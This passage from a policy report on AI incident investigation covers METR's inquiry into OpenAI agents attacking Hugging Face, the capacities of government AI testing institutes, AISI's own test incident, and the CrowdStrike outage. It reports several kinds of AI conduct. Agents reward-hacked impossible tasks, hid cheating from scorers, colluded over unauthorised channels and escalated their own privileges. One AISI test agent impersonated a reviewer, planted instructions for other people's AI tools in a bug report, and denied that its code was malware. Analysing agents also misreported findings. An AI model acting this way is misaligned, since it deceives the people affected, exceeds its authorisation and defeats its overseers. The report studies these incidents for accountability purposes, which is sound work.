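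The inquiry gives good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and 13 and what reasons they wrote down, because the team could check the transcripts against the message board. Its conclusion that impossible tasks contributed to the attack is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it by running the agents without those tasks. The team did not examine OpenAI's training, safeguards or response, so the inquiry offers no assurance about them. The team also did not verify OpenAI's technical report, which it had not seen before both reports came out on August 26. A board member or minister who hears that independent experts have investigated the attack should ask which of these subjects they covered.

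METR's inquiry into Claude's break-ins has broader terms. Anthropic promised access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and said employees could share confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR's November assessment was separate work, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the break-ins, so the public explanation of their cause is still Anthropic's.

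## What government testing institutes can do without the developer

METR and Redwood Research got access to OpenAI because the company invited them. Several governments employ experts on frontier models, and an official might expect them to step in when a model misbehaves, even without an invitation. The best-equipped government institute is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The European Union's AI Office mainly enforces the AI Act, but it can also evaluate models.

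AISI and CAISI know how to test models but can't make a developer cooperate. The AI Office can compel cooperation, at least for models on the European market, but it has no comparable public record of testing.

### Staff, money and legal standing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees in total and £360 million in government backing, presumably over several years. Some of the institute's leaders used to work for the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and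 Google DeepMind.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan, which explains why some press reports say AISI has six times CAISI's funding and others say eight. Transformer also says that AISI has more than three times as many staff, which would put CAISI at around 30 people. METR's team used about $67,000 in computing credits a day at OpenAI. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would last about 150 days if none of it went to salaries.

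Neither institute can match what developers pay. Below its senior leadership, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and the New York Times reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a "tour of duty". AISI has hired good people on these terms, but those on a tour of duty are likely to leave after a few years, and investigating how a particular company trains its models requires experience that takes time to build.

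The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators, so the total doesn't show how many could examine a model. Its advantage is Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a model through its programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can do this when a company's documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. A company that refuses risks a fine. The article doesn't mention weights, though a determined regulator could argue that they are covered.

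| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Around 30, by inference | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Legal basis | A research body within a ministry, with no regulatory power | An office within NIST; no statute sets out its duties | The EU AI Act |
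| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | The Act applies without one |
| Access to closed models | Unreleased models, and versions with cyber safeguards off | The same, with some testing in classified settings | Whatever it demands under Article 92, if the Act applies |

### What developers let the institutes see

An institute can test a released model through its public interface without any agreement with the developer. AISI's testers have found serious safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. The New York Times watched four of them use a custom program to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of the latest ChatGPT model. These tests show how well a model's safeguards work, but the safeguards also hide the model's underlying capabilities.

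An institute can test a model without its safeguards only if the developer supplies that version, and developers often do. AISI can switch off the classifiers that block hacking requests, and it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express, 2026).

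No public account describes a developer giving either institute the weights of a closed model. Public accounts differ on how much the institutes learn about training. AISI says that its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches", while the New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how top models are made. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details of particular models, which an investigator would need to find a root cause.

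AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It can't use them to run a closed model, which stays on the servers of the developer or its cloud partners, but they could be very useful for reading evidence. METR's team had to use OpenAI's own models to help read OpenAI's transcripts. AISI could instead run an open-weight model on British computers, as Hugging Face did on its own hardware, so the company under investigation would have no part in reading the evidence against it.

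An institute doesn't need the developer's permission to work with an open-weight model. CAISI evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and later GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to read its attack logs.

### Testing a model and investigating one

AISI's results on hacking are the best evidence that a government can reach its own view of a frontier model. AISI published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It has also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

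In this kind of testing, the institute sets the task, runs the model as often as it needs to, and keeps its own records. An incident investigator has to explain something that has already happened on someone else's computers, which requires the much wider access that METR's standard calls for. The voluntary agreements are for testing models. As Edwards describes them, CAISI's new agreements include no provisions for logs, internal models or interviews after an incident.

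AISI had tested GPT-5.6 before the July attack, but most of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI prototype that no pre-release test would have covered. The main published accounts don't credit any testing institute with noticing the attack, stopping it or finding its cause. CAISI was also losing its director, Chris Fall, whose resignation after three months in the job became public on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST took over as acting director. The European Commission had a report from OpenAI but did not ask the company detailed questions about the incident until November.

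American officials had started thinking about AI incidents before July. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented slides for NIST and CAISI titled *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space*. They cited the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for the government to build AI into its existing incident-response procedures. NIST has since announced voluntary CAISI guidance on incident readiness and response during training and evaluation, the setting in which the July attack began.

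METR's team arrived at OpenAI on the evening of July 29. AISI's experts might have been an obvious choice to join them, but the previous morning AISI had found that agents in its own tests were attacking strangers on the internet.

### AISI's own incident

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test comparing a new cyber range with an older one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran seven models through the two ranges, 122 runs in all. They gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to test the models' full capabilities. The unauthorised activity took place between July 25 and July 28.

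| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 looks far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in this table, but most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused what it had left behind. The nine runs are therefore not independent evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves.

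That agent's campaign lasted 34.5 hours. According to Willison's summary of AISI's technical report, the agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a real project that it appears to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, and then tried to get the change accepted:

- It created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code.
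- It emailed both of the people who maintain the project, using invented identities.
- It hid instructions in a bug report, hoping that other people's AI coding tools would follow them.
- When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, it denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

A maintainer rejected the change. Another user, suspicious of the code, ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

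The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. OpenAI's agents had passed messages through a private software store, but these agents used a public website, which any model with internet access can reach.

**Detection.** On the morning of July 28, general monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system watching what the agents did during the test, so the agent might have continued for longer if it had used an ordinary connection throughout. The stranger on GitHub had recognised the malware while the agent was still working.

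AISI also had some warning that this could happen. OpenAI had announced on July 21 that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, and AISI was running that model with open internet access four days later. AISI concedes that it was too slow to revisit its judgement about internet access as models improved. Willison found the lack of network restrictions more surprising than the agents' behaviour, which he thought was predictable with the classifiers off.

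**Containment.** AISI's team began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. It stopped all related tests, disabled staff access to the most capable models, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. On July 19, OpenAI had taken more than five hours to start stopping its runs. AISI had far fewer agents to stop, but it also had people looking at once who could tell that the activity was wrong and had the authority to end it. AISI could do this because it was running the tests itself, and it would have no machines to isolate in another organization's incident.

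**Publication.** AISI had published its report and a 35-page technical paper by August 5, eight days after the alert. OpenAI took 37 days after linking its agents to Hugging Face to publish its technical report, though it had a larger incident to explain. AISI gave the number of runs for the two models involved, described its own mistakes and said it would audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) notes that critics had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating their incidents, an accusation that is harder to make against a government body.

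AISI was slower to warn the companies concerned. OpenAI says it heard from AISI on August 3, six days after the alert. Other testers may have been running the same models with open internet access in the meantime, and the developers could have warned them. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted, but the report gives no date for this.

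AISI is also reporting on its own failure. GitHub can confirm part of the account, but the transcripts come from AISI. The institute said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still deciding the scope.

### What AISI could learn about the cause

AISI had complete records of its own runs, so it could look further than METR's team into whether impossible tasks lead agents to misbehave. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks this encouraged the agent to do so. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks can't be the full explanation.

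The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report lists five possible factors, including that the agents had open internet access and no instructions about what they were forbidden to do online. AISI set all these conditions and can change them. It has promised tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

AISI can't explain why an agent in those conditions would deceive a stranger. It says the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, but doesn't explain how the model came to behave that way. It also can't say when the agent understood that its targets were real, and calls the evidence so far mixed. To learn more, investigators would have to compare versions of Mythos 5 from different stages of training, which Anthropic has. AISI is working with both developers on the investigation and depends on them for this part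 of the answer, even though the incident happened on its own machines.

### Independence from the government of the day

An institute that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with developers and keep its own government's support. CAISI has struggled to keep that support. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The assessment of GLM-5.2 on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page suggests that the ban may not have covered Chinese models.

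CAISI has expertise that the administration could have used. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Yet CAISI played only a marginal role in the June decision to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier and that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but that the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among the president's advisers. When Anthropic later said that less capable models could do the same things, the public had no CAISI report to check this claim against.

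By November, the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two unnamed former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Regardless of whom it reports to, CAISI's official mandate would make it awkward for the center to investigate an American company. NIST describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government and assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

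AISI is in a stronger position. Jade Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If AISI found something alarming, the right people would probably hear about it that day. But no law establishes AISI, and a later government could cut its budget or give it other work. It also keeps much of its research private, so the public can't easily tell whether officials acted on a warning.

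The institutes' access could shrink even if no government decides to reduce it. Developers are now promoting private evaluation firms, whose access they can limit and whose findings they can disregard. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies can hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government body can see classified intelligence and hear from other victims, which a private evaluator usually can't.

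### The six tasks today

The table shows what each institute could do if a closed model, run by its developer, attacked a company tomorrow.

| Task | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only in its own tests, or if a developer, a victim or another agency tells it | The same | Receives the reports that the AI Act requires |
| Trace | Can help a victim read its logs; needs the developer's logs to identify the model | The same, with fewer people | Can demand the developer's records |
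| Stop | Its own tests only | Its own tests only, though its parent department can impose export controls | The Commission can restrict a model on the EU market |
| Diagnose | Can try to reproduce the behaviour if the developer provides the model; can't examine training | The same, with fewer people | Can demand the model and appoint experts to examine it |
| Repair | Can find weaknesses and retest the developer's fix | The same | Can demand that the developer reduce a risk |
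| Certify | Can test the repaired model and publish its opinion, which binds nobody | Can test it, but may be unable to publish | Can evaluate it, but has no routine approval process |

AISI is most useful for diagnosis and certification, provided the developer supplies the model. In July it could have run GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kinds of task and reported what the model did, without transcripts from OpenAI. It already knew how to break the model's safeguards. To test the internal prototype, it would have needed OpenAI to unlock the weights, which OpenAI did not do even for METR.

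Most entries in the AI Office's column, which looks the strongest, describe legal powers that nobody has tried in an emergency. The Commission's known requests to developers have been for information, which a company can provide in writing over several weeks. Receiving a model, running it safely and interpreting what it does would take specialists, secure computers and a test environment like the one where the incident happened. The Commission could appoint outside experts, but developers and the other institutes want to hire from the same small group. The dispute over whether the Act covers internal models could also delay the experts' work for months.

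If the attacking model had public weights, all three could download it and begin work the same day, running it without safeguards and comparing its behaviour with the victim's logs. They could publish their findings if their own governments allowed it, but they could not stop other copies of the model.

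## Incidents the developer cannot explain

AISI depended on Anthropic to explain why an agent had deceived a stranger, but a developer may not know the reason either. After some incidents, the developer's staff can describe what the model did and in what circumstances, but not why.

### Why the staff may not know

An engineer can usually find the faulty instruction in an ordinary program because a person wrote it. A frontier model instead learns its behaviour through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a model a prompt, scores its responses using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Staff choose the signals and their weights, but they have to test the model to find out what it has learned.

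Training is also too large for anyone to follow as it happens. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but that the scale makes it hard to ensure every task has a legitimate solution. To investigate the July attack, it reviewed the records of millions of training and test runs. Several causes may also have combined. If a developer suspects five changes, testing every combination would take 32 versions of the model.

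Investigators can look for a model's motive in its chain of thought, but that may omit something that influenced the model, and even a complete one won't show how training produced the motive. METR's team had the agents' raw reasoning and still could not explain some of what it saw. For example, the agents disguised their actions from the scorer but discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning, which a scorer could also have read. METR suggests that they had learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, or that they got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

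The attack lost momentum partly because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12, and METR also doesn't know why they stopped. By that morning, every agent it had identified as a central coordinator of the attack had stopped.

### Faults in the software around Claude, 2025

Anthropic almost fully explained the problems users reported with Claude's answers in 2025, because the cause lay in ordinary software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the model. On August 5, some requests began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 25, a configuration error made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, Anthropic's change to the code that selects each word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that translates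 code for a particular kind of chip.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. On August 29, a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers made the misdirected requests much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. According to *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, Anthropic had identified the root causes by September 12. That was 38 days after the earliest fault began.

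Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the company's tests missed the problem. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround added in December 2024 for a related problem had also been hiding the fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

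Anthropic's explanation is convincing because its engineers reproduced the compiler fault with a short piece of code, which they sent to the people who had developed the faulty operation. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Some uncertainty remained about which models the fault affected. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

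### OpenAI's explanation of the July attack

OpenAI published its explanation of the July attack 37 days after linking its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Its staff studied the agents' test records and the main model's training, so they could examine the part of the question that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out.

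Strong evidence suggests that impossible tasks were a cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has solved. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. However, an unsolved task may still be solvable, and AISI's tests had already shown that impossible tasks can't be the only cause.

OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and it gave some agents a far larger reasoning budget than its customers can buy. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. But hard tasks also take longer, so it is difficult to separate the effects of persistence and task difficulty.

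The third factor is training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training set up their own channels when the tool was unavailable, and the training rewarded them for it. In one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI says this "likely" made the idea of using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to the agents.

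The technical report also confirms that the agents who set up the July message board had trained while the earlier board and unauthorised internet access were available. This fits the feedback loop that the LessWrong critic suspected.

OpenAI found a similar trend in how agents treated the computers they were working on. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular timestamp. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time, and earned a reward. Over one training run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task in this way.

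These trends make training a likely cause, but they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's proof that a particular piece of code failed. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it searched its records, and several other things changed during the same training. A stronger test would train a version of the model without the suspect rewards and give it the same tasks. OpenAI's explanation does not rest on such a comparison.

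OpenAI ran one relevant experiment after the attack. It gave a model ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and supporting software that customers get, and found that the model's tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls this work preliminary and doesn't name the model. The result is useful for deciding how to run a model safely, but it doesn't help much in explaining where the tendency came from, because instructions can suppress a habit that training has left in place.

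OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier. The attack's scale was unusual, but AISI's tests went wrong in a similar way two weeks later, mostly with another company's model.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI ended an earlier problem within days, but it published much less evidence for the cause. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company could tell from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

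OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a post that Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". On May 2, eight days after the release began, it gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including one to the model's memory of users and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It called this an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". It reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

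Outsiders had little chance of settling the question. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt as part of its fix, so the two versions would have differed whether or not the prompt had caused the problem.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. They had no measurement to support this, and the company went ahead because its tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI later admitted this was the wrong decision.

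### When AI systems build the model

The testers' unease came from spending a lot of time with each new model. Developers are now giving AI systems much of the hands-on work of building models, which could leave fewer people who know a model that well.

Anthropic has published the clearest figures. In June it reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its working software in May 2026. In September it reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic measured both figures itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading.

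These numbers are easy to over-interpret. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a widely shared post that had presented the share of code as a share of staff. People can decide what to build and check the result while a model writes most of the code. Humans also supervise the research that Claude "leads".

Estimates of how much the work has sped up vary widely. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that, in its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other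 companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The Indian Express reports that METR also concluded that human researchers remain in control and mostly use the models as assistants.

Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

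By the more cautious figures, people still direct the work at Anthropic but write a minority of the code. This matters in an incident because the response team needs someone who remembers why a system works as it does. In 2025 Anthropic's engineers connected a fault in August to a workaround from the previous December. If Claude had written both pieces of code, and the person who approved them had only skimmed them, the engineers might have missed the connection. The team could ask Claude, but a new session would have no memory of the old one and would have to interpret the code much as a newcomer would.

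None of the three incidents above shows a company losing knowledge in this way, and AI could also help preserve it. If the developer keeps its coding agents' transcripts, an investigator may find a fuller account of a decision than most engineers would leave. Agents' records of their own work may be unreliable, however, so investigators should compare them with logs the agents could not alter. An official can ask a developer whether it keeps these transcripts for as long as it uses the code.

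Staff may also have to investigate an incident without their best tool. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's recent acceleration came from unreleased internal models. If one of those models misbehaved, the company would probably have to cut off access to it, as OpenAI did in July, and investigate without a model its researchers relied on. It might also need to check code that the model had written.

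METR had access to Anthropic's internal data but could not determine what was driving the acceleration. It says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

### AI systems as investigators

METR's inquiry at OpenAI depended on AI in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading, often managing other agents, and picked out a small number of passages for people to examine. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team tried to check it, but the agents' reports were often as hard to follow as the transcripts, so the investigators had to trust the agents to a substantial extent.

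The team found several errors late. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart for an early draft, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The agent that summarised this episode for METR did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. Another agent, which the team had review the episode, suggested that the summary might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

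METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have caught it. The model had taken part in the attack, and METR worried that reading about agents colluding could encourage it to collude too. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

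Future teams can reduce this risk by having people read a random sample of transcripts in full. Checking only the passages an agent selects won't show what the agent missed. A model from a different developer could analyse the same sample, so that people can concentrate on where the two analyses disagree. This should catch errors that only one model makes, though both could make the same mistake.

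### Acting without an explanation

A developer can make a model safer before it knows the cause of a problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Going back to an earlier version works well when the problem began with a recent change. It can also be worth doing on suspicion alone if it has little downside, as Anthropic judged with Sonnet 4. Going back would have helped much less in July, because no earlier version was known to be free of the behaviour, and OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models. OpenAI withdrew the model altogether, which stopped the behaviour without anyone having to understand it.

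If the developer wants to keep using the model, it can restrict what the model can reach and which tasks it receives. Better instructions also help, but OpenAI's hundredfold improvement would not be enough alone. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent found the 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. Another attack could therefore start even if only a very small fraction of agents disregarded their instructions, so network controls need to work when the instructions fail.

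The developer should then test the model again, using tests it designed after the incident. GPT-4o had passed OpenAI's usual checks, and Anthropic's usual tests had missed its three faults. Both companies have since built tests for the problems they missed. Before relying on a new test, staff should confirm that it detects the fault in the faulty version, because otherwise a pass is very little evidence that the fault is gone. This requires keeping the faulty version, which is another reason to lock weights away instead of deleting them.

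Whoever approves the restart should record which restrictions are in place because the incident is still unexplained, and what evidence would justify lifting each one. Otherwise, someone may later remove a restriction believing the problem is gone, as Anthropic's engineers did with their December workaround.

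## The CrowdStrike outage and repair that depends on the vendor

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and CrowdStrike could not reach them remotely. By contrast, a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can move every user to an earlier version at once, even if it can't explain the fault.

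### How one file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches a computer for signs of an attack. The part that runs on each machine is called the sensor. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor from time to time, and between versions it sends out small files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognise new methods of attack. The file that caused the outage was one of these. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault in enough detail to follow step by step:

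1. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new kind of rule. It covered named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The definition gave each rule 21 fields to match, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. For almost five months the mismatch did no harm. Every rule of this kind had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
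3. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules. One of them specified what the 21st value had to look like.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read past the end of the list and used what it found there as a memory address. The address was invalid.
5. The sensor did this inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program that makes such a mistake usually crashes alone, but in the kernel it brings down Windows.

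Several checks could have caught the mismatch before July 19 or stopped the file on the day.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test, March 5 | The test rule matched any value |
| Certification under Microsoft's programme for Windows drivers | It covered each sensor release with the rule files that existed at the time |
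| Four earlier rules, released in March and April | None needed the 21st value |
| Automatic check of the new rules, July 19 | It relied on the definition, which promised 21 values |

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the new rules because the stress test had gone well, earlier rules had worked, and it trusted the automatic check. The company did not run the new file on a test computer first. Since Windows programs use named pipes constantly, a test computer would probably have crashed almost at once.

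### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike reversed the update at 05:27 UTC. Computers that came online after that were safe, as were Macs and Linux machines. But the sensor stores its rule files on the computer's disk, and its driver loads early in startup to catch malicious software that also starts early. A crashed machine that restarted would load the driver, read the same file and crash again, usually before it could download the correction.

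The manual repair was simple, and customers could do it without understanding the fault. Someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. GeekWire reports that CrowdStrike outlined these steps, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) credits CrowdStrike with recommending the workaround.

But they had to delete the file on each machine, often in person. Many companies also encrypt their disks with a Windows feature called BitLocker, which may require a long recovery key first. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* covered one attempt to get around this requirement. A company that kept its keys on a server that had also crashed would have had to repair that server first.

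Microsoft had not caused the outage, but it sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers and published repair scripts. It worked with CrowdStrike on a faster fix for machines in its Azure cloud and shared information with Amazon and Google. Microsoft could help on this scale because it makes the operating system. On July 20, it reported that the outage had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but did not explain how it had counted them.

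### How long recovery took

By the evening of July 24, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of its level the week before, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The figure reached about 99 percent, which is within the normal weekly variation, on July 29, almost 11 days after the 78-minute exposure.

These percentages make the recovery look quicker than it was for the computers that crashed, because they count every Windows sensor, including those that never received the file. If half of the computers had crashed, 97 percent overall would mean that about 94 percent of those were back. A connected sensor also doesn't show that the business using the computer was working normally again.

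Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says that American and United were almost back to normal within three days. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* reports that Delta says it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

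Delta and its suppliers disagree about why it recovered more slowly than other airlines. Ed Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said the company depended more on Windows than other airlines did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, according to Fortune (2024). CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their help, and they blame its ageing systems. Whoever is right, the same file disrupted some customers far more than others, so the state of a customer's own systems must have mattered a good deal.

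### Counting the losses

Delta estimates that it lost more than $500 million, but it is suing for damages, so it has an interest in a high number. The most widely quoted total came from Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud failures. It estimated that the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. Parametrix modelled those losses instead of adding up companies' accounts, and its figure excludes smaller firms, public services and most of the world outside the United States.

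Adding up individual claims would not give a reliable total either, because the same loss can be counted twice, once by the company that suffered it and again by the company that compensated it. United's cyber insurer has told a federal court that it owes the airline nothing because third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

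CrowdStrike is still paying for the outage too. In its report to investors for the quarter to April 30, 2026, the company recorded about $18 million in expenses from the incident and related matters, after insurance.

### What governments could do

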